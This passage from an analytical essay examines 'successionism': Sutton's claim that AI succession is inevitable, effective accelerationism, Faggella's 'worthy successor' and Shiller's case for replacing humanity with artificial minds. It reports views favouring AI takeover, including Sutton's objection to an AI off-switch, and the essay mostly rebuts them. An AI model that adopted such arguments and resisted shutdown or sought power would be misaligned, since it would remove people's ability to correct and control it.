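The implant saves five minutes in both cases. Leaving the person out saves 20, and this matters much more once the AI is fast, because the job then takes a sixth of the time. A company would keep the person only if those 15 minutes of thought improved the result enough to be worth the wait. That depends on the quality of the person's thinking, which a faster link does not improve.

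An implant could help more if it let the AI pick up things the person hasn't said. Jiang describes how a high-bandwidth implant might detect tiredness, emotions, or a word that someone is about to say. But a word that comes to mind can be wrong, and people cancel actions they have begun to prepare. If the AI waits for the person to confirm what it has read, the pair can act only as fast as the person decides. If it doesn't wait, it acts on impulses the person might have rejected, and it is hard to see how that keeps the person in charge.

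Machines might also put knowledge and skills into the brain. Jiang doubts that this could work for physical skills, because one pianist's brain activity suits that pianist's hands, and someone with different hands would still have to practise. Facts might be easier to transfer, but Jiang leaves that question open.

Kurzweil's version of merger avoids some of these objections because the machines would do part of the thinking, not just carry messages. But the biological share of the mind would shrink to almost nothing. Musk's version keeps the human mind at its present size, so it falls further behind machines each year. The number of recorded neurons has typically doubled every seven years, while the amount of computing a fixed sum buys has doubled every 16 months over the long run, which amounts to about a 38-fold increase in seven years.

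People could also remain important by having the final say. This takes so little bandwidth that a keyboard is fast enough. At 10 bits a second, someone can choose among about a thousand options in one second, and refusing takes only one bit. Whether the final say has any effect depends on whether the machines and their owners have to obey it, and whether a rival who ignores the rule can get ahead by not waiting for an answer. Altman seems to have seen part of this in 2017, when he ended his essay by saying that the merge would need worldwide coordination and that this doesn't happen quickly.

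## Richard Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable

Altman thought merging with AI would need worldwide coordination. Richard Sutton doubts that humanity can coordinate on such a scale, the first step in his argument that succession will happen whatever people want. Sutton is a professor of computing science at the University of Alberta and a founder of reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. He and his collaborator Andrew Barto won the 2024 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, according to MacPherson's *AI's architect* (2025).

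Sutton was already speaking publicly about succession in 2023. In *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Rifat describes a conference session that June at which Sutton called it arrogant to presume that human goals are best. Sutton thought people might sometimes treat AIs as citizens instead of tools (though not self-driving cars), and that keeping powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical. He warned that enslaved AIs might eventually assert their place as our "successors". In July he gave a keynote called "AI Succession" at a conference in Shanghai.

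By September 2025 Sutton had reduced his case to four premises. He gave them in another Shanghai speech, which Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) summarises, and then more fully in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people don't agree on how the world should be run.
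2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable, though it could turn out well or badly. He maintains this view in the summary of a February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, where he calls AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe.

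Sutton's conclusion covers merger as well as succession, because augmented humans could be people with implants or uploaded minds. This breadth makes the conclusion easier to defend but less informative.

"Inevitable" is also a strong word for a conclusion that depends on four claims. If each claim had a 90% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%. For the conclusion to be 95% certain, each claim would have to be almost 99% certain.

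### Can governments agree to stop?

Governments have sometimes restrained a technology even though humanity has no single authority. In 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, though they agreed on little about how the world should be run. France and China refused to sign, but France ended its atmospheric tests in 1974 and China in 1980. Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which governments phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

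Other attempts to restrict weapons failed. At The Hague in 1899, Germany and other powers promised not to use shells designed to spread poison gas. In 1915 German troops released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres, and Britain and France soon used gas too. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority and offered to give up its own bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested a bomb three years later.

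Under the successful agreements, countries could detect cheating because fallout and ozone-destroying gases drift across borders. They also gave up fairly little, since they could still test bombs underground and chemical companies could develop substitutes for the gases. The German army, by contrast, hoped poison gas would break the deadlock in the trenches, and the Soviet Union would have had to go without a weapon its rival already had.

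Governments would have to give up a great deal under an agreement to stop short of superintelligence, and whether they could detect cheating depends on what it takes to build one. Inspectors could find a huge data centre by its electricity use, but Sutton is trying to make such data centres unnecessary. In an MIT lecture reported in The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he said that the core of an intelligent agent might take only about five pages of code. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, his new company, Oak Lab, wants to run a mind with a trillion adjustable parameters on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. If Oak Lab succeeds, a ban would be about as hard to enforce as a ban on a short book, and Joy's proposal to relinquish dangerous knowledge would fail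 for much the reason Moravec gave. But this is a reason to reach an agreement while the hardware is still large and expensive, and it doesn't show that an agreement is impossible now.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, makes a similar objection in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*. He agrees with Sutton that people should steer towards good futures, but he doesn't accept that humans will always be unable to coordinate. Sutton's conclusion follows only if his premise, which describes the world as it is now, stays true indefinitely.

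Sutton also doesn't want the kind of coordination that he says is missing. At a conference in Edmonton in 2025, he described calls to pause AI, limit its computing power or align it with people's goals as centralised control driven by fear, and compared them to controls on speech, tariffs and economic sanctions. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he prefers "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines with different goals work to their mutual benefit, though he admitted that humans often "suck" at this.

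A treaty is itself a form of decentralised cooperation. The countries that signed the Montreal Protocol had different goals and no common ruler, and each joined because it expected to benefit. Sutton could reply that a treaty on AI would need far more intrusive policing, and he would probably be right. But that is a drawback of a ban, and someone who campaigns against a policy because of its drawbacks presumably thinks it could happen.

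### The bitter lesson

Sutton's premises about what researchers will achieve get their best support from a short essay he wrote in 2019. Sutton, in *The Bitter Lesson*, claims that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of more computing power have ended up beating methods that rely on human knowledge, "and by a large margin". He gives the falling cost of computing as the ultimate reason. Researchers build in what they know because it helps straight away and, as he said at MIT, because it is personally satisfying. Then computing gets cheaper, and programs that search or learn for themselves overtake theirs. One of his examples is computer vision, in which programs that learned their own ways of processing images beat programs that people had written to detect edges. (Moravec had based his estimate of the brain's power on programs of the older kind.)

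In a simple model, a program with built-in human knowledge starts out 50 times better than one that learns for itself, but only the learning program improves, in proportion to the computing power it gets. If the computing power that a fixed budget buys doubles every 16 months, the learning program catches up in about seven and a half years. If chips stopped improving after three years, the learning program would remain about ten times worse. The bitter lesson therefore depends on computing continuing to get cheaper.

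The lesson makes it more likely that researchers will build human-level intelligence, because they don't have to understand everything the machine will need to know. It also gives a reason to expect them to go further, since a machine that learns from its own experience isn't limited to what people can teach it. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, learned partly from human games. Its successor AlphaZero used none and would beat AlphaGo every time, as Patel pointed out. Nothing special happened when these programs reached the human level. Machines are also likely to have very uneven abilities, so by the time one matches people at its weakest skill, it will probably be far ahead at others. Stopping at exactly human level would therefore take deliberate effort, so Sutton's claim that researchers will go further is perhaps the strongest of the four.

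Sutton's argument doesn't depend on his claim that people will figure out how intelligence works, because they could build a superintelligence without understanding it. He thinks large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are a dead end because they mostly imitate people and stop learning once they are in use. He told Sequoia Capital that fluent language is perhaps a quarter of intelligence. If he is wrong, and the rapid growth in the length of tasks these models can complete leads to superintelligence, succession could come sooner than he expects and without people understanding how intelligence works.

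Sutton's alternative is a design called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An agent notices some feature of its world, such as the sound a toy makes, and sets itself the problem of making it happen again. By trial and error it learns a way of acting, which Sutton calls an option, that solves the problem. It then learns what usually happens when it uses that option, and plans with this knowledge. New features lead to new problems, so the agent can keep forming more abstract ideas without anyone supplying them.

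Researchers can't yet build OaK on a large scale. An agent has to learn continually, but an ordinary neural network often overwrites what it knew when it trains on something new. Sutton calls this "totally curable". He wants each connection in the network to have its own learning rate, so that most hardly change with any one experience, and he wants to keep adding new random units for the network to try out. But he also said at MIT that researchers had needed reliable continual learning for 40 years and still didn't have it. He could argue that they will eventually succeed because evolution produced brains that learn continually. That is a good reason to think the problem can be solved, but it doesn't help predict when.

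### How much depends on the trend

Moravec's forecast depends much more on the hardware trend than Sutton's does. In his 1993 essay *The Age of Robots*, Moravec expected half a century of growing computer power to take robots through animal-like stages to human reasoning. If computers stopped improving, robots would stop advancing through those stages. Sutton says only that researchers will succeed eventually, so a hardware slowdown would delay that success without refuting his forecast, unless intelligence turned out to need more computing than anyone could ever afford.

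Patel asked Sutton whether the bitter lesson would still hold once there were millions of AI researchers, who might make hand-built solutions worthwhile again. Sutton replied, "Who cares about that?" He called the lesson an empirical observation about one 70-year period that need not apply to the next 70 years. This claim is more modest than Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, and it is consistent with Sutton's argument because he doesn't use the lesson to calculate a date. But without the lesson, his evidence that researchers will reach superintelligence is mainly that brains exist and that people are persistent.

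Sutton does extrapolate from trends when he is planning a product. He justified Oak Lab's target of 20 watts by assuming that performance doubles every 18 months, in line with Moore's law, which gives about a hundredfold improvement in ten years. A mind that needs 2,000 watts today would then need 20. Trends are useful for this kind of planning, as Kurzweil found when he was designing reading machines.

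### Does power go to the most intelligent?

Among humans, intelligence alone is a poor guide to power. The physicists who designed the first atomic bombs were some of the cleverest people alive, but politicians and generals decided how to use the bombs. In July 1945, about 70 scientists signed a petition asking President Truman not to bomb Japan without first offering it terms of surrender, and Truman never saw it. Xerox researchers built a personal computer with windows and a mouse in 1973, but Apple and Microsoft made most of the money from the idea. Germany lost the First World War to countries with more people, money and raw materials, though it had led the world in many sciences in 1914.

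Sutton could answer that all these people had roughly the same kind of brain, and that superintelligence would differ from us as we differ from chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people decide. This comparison supports his argument better than any example from human politics.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, disagreed with this view at the 2023 session. He said that history has almost no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones, and that people who equate intelligence with dominance are projecting human hierarchies onto AI. The historical claim seems wrong, since people have hunted many animals to extinction, including New Zealand's moa, usually without meaning to. Agüera y Arcas's claim that intelligence need not bring a wish to dominate is more plausible. Rifat reports that Sutton agreed with him and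 said he aimed to find approaches that avoid dominance. It is hard to see how Sutton can rely on this if power inevitably goes to whoever is most intelligent.

Much of the argument also depends on the definition of intelligence. Sutton likes John McCarthy's, which is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Something extremely good at achieving goals would tend to acquire money and power, because they help with almost any goal. But that ability also has parts that aren't computational, such as having a body, owning property and getting other people to obey. A program can therefore outperform every human at a computational task, as chess programs do, without owning anything.

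A superintelligent program would therefore bring power first to the people who own it. Machines would gain power of their own if their owners gave it to them or if they took it. *What will be left for us to work on?*, a 2026 talk, takes the prospect of self-improving AI seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. If that is right, people will have time to decide how much authority to hand over.

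They may hand it over anyway, since companies and armies that wait for a human decision can lose to rivals that don't. A commenter on *Alignment and succession*, an essay against successionism, points out that machines could gradually displace people in this way without violating anyone's property rights. Governments could prevent this only by acting together. So the claim that power goes to the most intelligent depends partly on Sutton's claim that humanity can't coordinate. Both could turn out to be false if governments cooperated.

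### What "inevitable" leaves open

Sutton gives no date for succession, which would presumably come after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. BetaKit reports that he has put the chance of something resembling AGI at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040.

If there is a 1% chance every year that someone breaks a ban on superintelligence, the chance that the ban fails is 63% within a century and 95% within three centuries. This is probably the best argument that coordination can only postpone succession, but it assumes that the annual risk never falls. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every 20 years as inspectors improve, the chance that the ban ever fails is only about 25%. Better technology might make cheating easier instead, as Sutton's plans for a 20-watt mind suggest, so a ban's chances depend on whether enforcement improves faster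 than evasion.

Even an inevitable outcome can be worth delaying. Everyone dies eventually, but people still care whether they die at 20 or at 80. A 200-year ban would let several generations live out their lives in a human world and give them time to learn how to make a successor that treats people well.

Sutton's conclusion also leaves open what form succession would take. It would be true if the most powerful beings in a thousand years were people with improved brains who remembered us fondly, or if machines killed everyone in 2035. *Alignment and succession* distinguishes between humans no longer steering the future and humans no longer being the ones whose experiences matter. Sutton's premises are about power, so at most they support the first of these. When an interviewer from Sequoia Capital asked whether humans would become irrelevant if Oak Lab succeeded, Sutton said he didn't think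 that was true at all.

Learning that succession is inevitable is therefore not enough for people to decide how to feel about it. They would also need to know which version they will get, and their choices might affect that. The speakers at the 2023 session agreed that culture and individual decisions can matter, even though technology can seem to follow a fixed path.

### The age of design

Sutton wants people to think positively about succession, and one reason he gives is the history of the universe. He told Patel that it has had four great stages, in which dust forms stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed things. He calls the new stage the age of design, which is also in the title of the Edmonton talk, *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design*.

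Sutton calls plants, animals and people replicators because they can make copies of themselves without understanding how they work, as parents do when they have an intelligent child. Designers understand what they make, so they can change it quickly and however they like. The things people have designed so far, such as buildings and tools, can't design anything themselves. Intelligent machines could, and Sutton expects AIs to design other AIs until everything is designed and built.

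The physicist Max Tegmark drew a similar distinction earlier. In Scientific American's *Will AI Enable the Third Stage of Life on Earth?*, he describes bacteria as Life 1.0 because both their bodies and their behaviour evolved. Humans are Life 2.0 because their bodies evolved, but they can redesign much of their mental "software" by learning languages and skills. Life 3.0 would design its body as well. On this account, design is a matter of degree and humans already design part of themselves, so it is less obvious that something else must succeed them.

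Sutton's own research doesn't fit his division very well. He wants an agent that starts with no built-in knowledge of the world and learns everything from experience. Its makers might fully understand its five pages of code without knowing what its trillion parameters contain, much as parents understand roughly how children learn without knowing what a particular child will believe. He also told Sequoia Capital that people will copy trained agents instead of training each new one from scratch, which is replication by his own definition, because nobody would fully understand the intelligence being copied.

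The larger point still holds despite these objections, because AIs that redesign themselves would be something new on Earth. But a new stage isn't necessarily a good one. Whether anyone has a duty to help the universe reach it is a separate question, which effective accelerationists answer more boldly than Sutton does.

Sutton also says that people can choose whether to see AIs as their offspring. They can be proud of the machines and celebrate their achievements, or they can decide that the machines "are not us" and be horrified. He finds this puzzling because people hold their views so strongly that it hardly feels like a choice. Moravec had called robots our children because he expected them to learn our skills and share our values, a prediction that could prove false. Sutton instead bases the relationship on an attitude, which can't be false but also doesn't predict how the machines will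 behave. Adoptive parents also choose to regard a child as their own, and this rightly changes what they owe the child, but it doesn't make the child kind.

### Patel's objections

Patel accepted all four premises but disagreed with Sutton that kinship with our successors should reassure us. He pointed out that the Nazis were human, and that if we expected the next generation to be Nazis, we would be very worried about handing power to them.

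Sutton answered that most people already have little influence over what happens. They don't control nuclear weapons, and even as a citizen he often feels that nobody controls the nation states. He has made the same point on Daniel Faggella's podcast, in an episode called *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*. This is partly true, but people with little control usually try to get more. Voters can remove a government, and the governments that own nuclear weapons consist of humans who would die in a nuclear war. Succession might take away both protections.

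Sutton also said that people's feelings about change depend on how good they think the present is, and that he thinks it is pretty bad. Patel replied that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes, and that a Russian in the 1900s who thought the tsar was governing badly would still have been wise to ask what would replace him. Sutton didn't really answer this. Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, calls the idea that machines could hardly do worse than humanity a dangerously attractive lure. Stewart thinks machines can never be fit to lead, because without a nervous system they can't feel pain or love and so can't fully grasp how their actions affect others. That goes too far, since many people with working nervous systems have been monstrous rulers, and Stewart doesn't prove that no machine could feel. But he is right that humanity's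 poor record isn't evidence that machines would do better.

Sutton then warned against feeling entitled to a future that always suits us because "we are here first". He thinks people have limited control over the long run and would do better to work on their own lives and families. He said that insisting the whole future go one's own way is "kind of aggressive" and leads to conflict with people who want something else.

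However, people can object to losing power over their lives because they have lives to lose, whether or not they arrived first. Sutton's warning also applies to the people building superintelligence. If it is aggressive to impose one's preferred future on everyone else, then a company is surely being aggressive when it creates humanity's successor over most people's objections.

Patel suggested raising AIs the way sensible parents raise children, giving them good values without planning their careers. When Sutton asked whether there are any universal values, Patel said he didn't think so, but that parents still teach their children to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton seemed willing to accept this. He is more hostile to direct control. According to Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, he asked the Wall Street Journal whether parents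 would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Most parents would be appalled by the button, but they accept that police can arrest their grown-up children. A superintelligence that no one could switch off would have more freedom than any human child.

Sutton told the same newspaper that there is nothing sacred about humanity, and that if we really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK" for us to go. He also told Patel that change should be voluntary and that nobody should impose it on others, which he called a very important point. That condition would protect people much better than kinship does.

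The idea of voluntary succession is also very hard to reconcile with Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable. If succession will happen whether or not people agree to it, it isn't voluntary. Even if Sutton means only that nobody should be forced to have an implant or work for a machine, people who refuse will still lose power if it goes to the most intelligent. For succession to be voluntary, people would have to be able to refuse and have the rest of the world respect their refusal, which would take the coordination that Sutton says humanity can't manage.

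## Effective accelerationism and the "worthy successor"

Sutton expects succession to happen whether or not people want it. Other successionists think people should bring it about and would be wrong to hold the machines back. Google co-founder Larry Page is the best-known early example, although nearly everything publicly known about his view comes from other people.

At a birthday party for Elon Musk in 2015, Page argued that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* takes this from a book by the physicist Max Tegmark. In the version in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Page added that it would be wrong to restrain digital minds and that the best minds should win. (This version dates the conversation to 2017, which is when Tegmark's book came out.)

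Musk gave his own account in April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI. He said he had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had replied that this would be fine so long as AI survived. Musk called that insane, and Page called him a "speciesist", according to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* that Musk told the jury OpenAI exists because of this insult.

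Musk had a motive for telling the story this way, because his case depended on OpenAI having started as a charity to keep AI away from companies like Google. The jury rejected the lawsuit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but it didn't have to decide what Page had said. Tegmark's account is better evidence because he published it nine years before the trial.

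The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970 for caring less about suffering when the sufferer isn't human, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous. Page made a much bigger accusation when he used the word against someone who wanted humans to survive.

### Verdon's "will of the universe"

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist, launched effective accelerationism, or e/acc, on Twitter in May 2022. He used the name Beff Jezos, and The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* describes the reaction as a mixture of praise, criticism and bafflement. The name plays on effective altruism, a charitable movement with many members who want to slow AI down. Two months later Verdon and another pseudonymous writer, as Jezos and bayeslord (2022), explained their reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. It goes roughly like this:

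1. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy (roughly, the disorder) of an isolated system never falls. Free energy, the kind that can do useful work, gets used up.
2. When an outside source supplies energy, matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation.
3. Life is one such arrangement. Living things that copy themselves use up energy faster, so evolution is a special case of the same process.
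4. Intelligence helps living things find more energy. Companies and markets are larger intelligences that do the same.
5. The universe therefore favours bigger and more intelligent civilisations.
6. People should follow this "will of the universe" by speeding it up.

Verdon writes that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and that intelligence will have to move into other materials to reach the stars. He expects future minds to regard attachment to the human form as we regard the belief that the sun goes round the Earth. He also argues that humans would never have existed if every species in our ancestry had been afraid of its own offshoots. That is true, but the fact that we benefited from our ancestors' replacement doesn't show that they had any reason to welcome it.

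The notes also contain a political argument, which probably explains more of the movement's appeal. Verdon thinks officials can't steer a chaotic economy with simple models, and that markets adapt better because they try many things at once. He cites the statistician R. A. Fisher's theorem that average fitness rises in proportion to how much fitness varies. Suppose an industry is split evenly between firms that grow by 10% a year and firms that grow by 30%. Average growth is 20% in the first year and 20.8% in the second, because the faster firms then make up 54% of the industry. If every firm grew by 20%, the average would stay at 20%.

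This is a reasonable argument for experiments but a poor one for replacing humanity. If a single kind of machine took over everywhere, selection would have much less variety to work on, and a failed experiment could not be reversed. Fisher's theorem also concerns whatever spreads fastest, whether good or bad. Verdon attacks "technocratic control", but his own argument is also technocratic because it relies on physics to settle the decision.

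Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) lists some well-known sympathisers. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen named e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company. But an investor can like the movement's hostility to regulation without wanting machines to succeed humanity.

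### Where the physics stops

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* cites real physics. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes through England's derivation and finds no mistakes in it. It starts from a result that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999:

P(backwards) / P(forwards) = e^(−ΔS)

P(forwards) is the probability of some process, P(backwards) is the probability of the same process in reverse, and ΔS is the entropy the forward process adds to its surroundings, in units of Boltzmann's constant. For example, a 170-gram billiard ball rolling at 2 metres a second has 0.34 joules of energy, which friction turns into heat as the ball stops. At room temperature, that makes ΔS about 8 × 10¹⁹. The chance that the heat will set the ball rolling again is e^(−ΔS), which is effectively zero.

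England then compares two outcomes that could develop from the same starting point. Four things make one outcome more likely than the other:

- It is closer to thermal equilibrium.
- It could more easily turn back into the starting point.
- The process leading to it dissipates more work on average.
- The amount dissipated varies less between the possible routes.

Verdon's argument relies on the third, but the others can outweigh it. The LessWrong essay imagines a tree and its soil sealed behind a barrier that lets only light and heat through. Sunlight ends up as heat whether it hits leaves or bare earth, so the tree makes hardly any difference to dissipation. The tree eventually dies, and a rotting tree is closer to equilibrium than a living one.

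The same is true of the whole Earth. A joule that arrives as sunlight at 6,000 kelvins and leaves as heat at 288 kelvins produces roughly 1/288 − 1/6,000, or 0.0033, joules per kelvin of entropy, whether or not the planet has life. Mercury, which has no life, has about a seventh of the Earth's area but gets between 4.6 and 10.6 times as much sunlight per unit of area, so it dissipates between about two-thirds and one and a half times as much energy in total as the Earth does.

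Life does increase dissipation in some places, as Verdon could reply, since a forest is darker than a desert and absorbs more light. But black rock also absorbs more light than sand does. If dissipation were the aim, it wouldn't require a superintelligence, because people could plant trees in the Sahara or paint it black with the same effect.

The universe as a whole doesn't meet England's conditions either. His equation applies to systems that get usable energy from outside, as the Earth does from the sun, and the universe has no known outside source. Smaller regions do qualify, so a future civilisation might too, but whether it thrives depends on details of chemistry and biology that the equation leaves out. A comment on *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* quotes England's own 2015 warning that the idea should seem too simple to be true, because the reality is more complicated.

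The second law also doesn't determine how fast processes happen, which is a problem for a movement devoted to acceleration. Diamond, for example, is less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure, yet diamonds last for billions of years. A smaller oddity is that Verdon's business aims to build the world's most efficient computers, which would dissipate less energy per calculation. He could answer that cheaper calculations will lead people to do many more of them, and he may well be right, but that argument rests on economics rather than the second law.

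### Faggella's symposium

Effective accelerationists trust competition to produce good successors. Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, thinks people should instead decide what would deserve to replace them and then build it. He thinks the purpose of developing AI is to create what he calls a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future of life.

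Faggella's two main criteria for a worthy successor are consciousness and what he calls autopoiesis. The successor would have experiences, preferably far richer than ours, and would keep developing new abilities and new kinds of value. A machine that turned the galaxy into paperclips would fail the second criterion, however intelligent it was.

Guests on Faggella's interview series describe the worthy successor differently. According to The Trajectory's *Martin Rees*, the astrophysicist and former president of the Royal Society regards humanity as a stepping stone to minds that design their own successors. Rees would have people step aside if those minds were conscious, and he thinks wasting the chance of a more diverse future would be a greater tragedy than losing our species. In The Trajectory's *Kristian Rönn*, the head of a start-up that works on AI hardware governance hopes for a "blissful"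 successor beyond Darwinian life. His view is nearly the opposite of Verdon's, in which competition determines the successor.

In *Should The Future Be Human?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2024) says he would more readily accept successors that were conscious, were clearly separate individuals, and cared about art, science and philosophy. He points out that some of these traits would arise without being designed in. Even a machine that only wanted paperclips would study physics to make more of them, though it might have no use for music.

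These lists describe a good successor but don't specify who would test a candidate. A company that had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on one would have a strong incentive to judge it worthy.

In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences. To attend, Samuel had to agree to quote only the keynote speakers by name. Attendees came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that help shape US AI policy. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told them he wanted AI to be a tool that lets humans flourish. Faggella replied that Carson was brave, because this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

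In his own talk, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further, he asked, shouldn't people let it? He said it would be silly to try to preserve the species as it is, and the audience applauded loudly.

They did not all want the same thing, and some didn't call themselves successionists. Samuel found transhumanists, who want to improve humans and preserve some version of them, and posthumanists, who want descendants that leave humanity behind. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist proposed letting AI work out how to merge with people and then control its own evolution and ours. He expected only a select group of humans to survive. A researcher at one of the big AI companies didn't mind if none did. He said the human spirit would live on in AIs because they have learnt from human writing.

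The researcher's argument is too broad because it would also apply to libraries. They too are full of human writing, but nobody would think humanity had survived because its libraries had.

### Shiller's case for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller made a much more careful case in 2017, without appealing to thermodynamics or cosmic destiny. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues from premises that can be put like this:

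1. People will be able to build artificial minds that match natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness.
2. It will be fairly easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
3. If people can greatly improve the lives of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should, even if this changes who those generations are.
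4. Land, energy and materials are limited, and they would support better lives if they went to artificial beings instead of humans.
5. Humanity could come to an end gradually and in comfort, so the cost to people now alive would be low.

He concludes that once such beings are possible, we should engineer our own extinction to make room for them.

Nobody would have to die early, because people would either have artificial children instead of human ones or make each generation much smaller than the last. If every couple had one child, the population would halve with each generation and fall from eight billion to one in about 33 generations, or a thousand years. Shiller rules out forcing anyone. He leaves open whether refusing would be wrong, and says only that replacement would be the "good and decent thing" for the species to do.

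Shiller defends premise 3, the central one, by comparing it with our duties over global warming. Suppose people two centuries from now would have an average well-being of 60 on some scale if we used clean energy, and 30 if we used dirty energy. The choice of energy also affects which couples meet and when they have children, so the two policies would lead to entirely different people. If the people born under the dirty energy policy have lives worth living, none of them can complain, since they would not exist otherwise. Most people still think it would be wrong to choose dirty energy for a small gain. So it must matter how well future people live, whoever they are.

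If artificial beings could have a well-being of 90, the step up from 60 would be as large as the step from 30 to 60. Shiller argues that if we must not choose 30 over 60 for our own convenience, we seem to have some reason to choose 90 over 60 when it requires little sacrifice from us.

One objection is that people owe future beings good enough lives, not the best possible ones. If 50 is good enough, using dirty energy is wrong but having ordinary human children is fine. Shiller would answer that nearly every policy helps some future people and harms others, so we could never act if benefits counted for nothing. That is right, but the benefits may still not be enough to justify ending humanity.

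Shiller considers improving humans instead, which would be a kind of merger. He thinks this would be harder, because evolution didn't make our bodies easy to repair, and improved humans would still need food and space. Others might object that struggle and failure give life depth. He answers that designers could include as much struggle as is good for a person, and that humans would be extraordinarily lucky to have exactly the right amount already. For people who value diversity, he suggests keeping a few small human communities. This concedes more than he seems to notice, because humanity would then not go extinct.

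Premise 2 may be the hardest to satisfy in practice. Designers would need to know what makes life good for an unfamiliar kind of mind, and then build a mind that has it. AI developers today train a model and then run tests to find out what it is like, so they are far from being able to choose its character. This need not defeat Shiller's argument, which is only about what people should do once they have such control. He also accepts that readers who find the conclusion unacceptable may take that as a reason to reject one of his assumptions.

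### From what happens to what should

Even if Verdon's physics were right, it wouldn't follow that people should help the process along. As *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* points out, high infant mortality was natural too, and people chose to fight it. Nobody would need to accelerate the tendency towards greater intelligence if it were as strong as gravity, and if people can resist it, they need a reason not to. A reader commenting on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagines a doctor who declines to treat your mother's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil.

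Verdon's defenders have a stronger argument if they appeal to survival instead of the universe. Values last only as long as somebody holds them, and a society that stops growing may lose out to one that doesn't. Anyone who wants their values to last therefore has a reason to favour growth, whatever those values are. This is a sensible argument for keeping a society strong, but it gives people little reason to hand everything to machines, because the society's values would then be lost unless the machines shared them. It also can't show that the values that survive are good, since slave-owning empires spread successfully for centuries.

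### Value to whom

Samuel objects that successionists talk as if a cosmic judge were handing out marks. Samuel writes that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us".

This objection works well against Faggella's flame, which sounds valuable in itself no matter who carries it. Shiller can answer it because he compares how good lives are for the beings who live them, and an artificial person's happiness would be valuable to that person, just as yours is to you.

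But the artificial person doesn't exist yet, and if nobody builds it, there is no one for whom this is a loss. Shiller replies that the same is true of the people who would live in the clean-energy future, and we care about them. It does seem to matter that whoever lives in the future lives well, but it is much less clear that we should change who lives then in order to raise average well-being.

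In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher makes a milder argument that avoids this problem. He thinks that making artificial offspring could give our own lives more meaning, partly because human-like lives would then continue after we die. Since he sees the offspring as valuable to us as well as to themselves, he has a reason to create them alongside humans but no reason to replace humans with them.

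### A world with nobody in it

Rees, Shiller and Faggella would each accept mach
successors only if the machines were conscious. If they wrongly judged a machine to be conscious, eight billion people would be replaced by something that experiences nothing.

Jezos and bayeslord say no one needs to worry about unconscious "zombies", because these would be at a disadvantage against conscious minds. They assume that consciousness appears by itself once intelligence is large and complex enough, which is the point in dispute. Chess programs already beat every human player and, as far as anyone can tell, experience nothing.

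Shiller has a better argument that machines could have experiences. If artificial parts can do everything that neurons do, a machine built from them would behave as we do because of similar processes inside it. For much the same reason, we believe that other animals have experiences. The argument is stronger for close copies of the brain than for chatbots, which learnt to talk about feelings from what humans had written about them.

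Suppose artificial lives would be ten times as good as human ones if the machines were conscious, and worth nothing if they weren't. Someone who only maximises expected well-being should then replace humanity with machines once the chance that the machines are conscious passes 10%. At 11%, this would mean accepting an 89% chance that no one would be left to experience anything.

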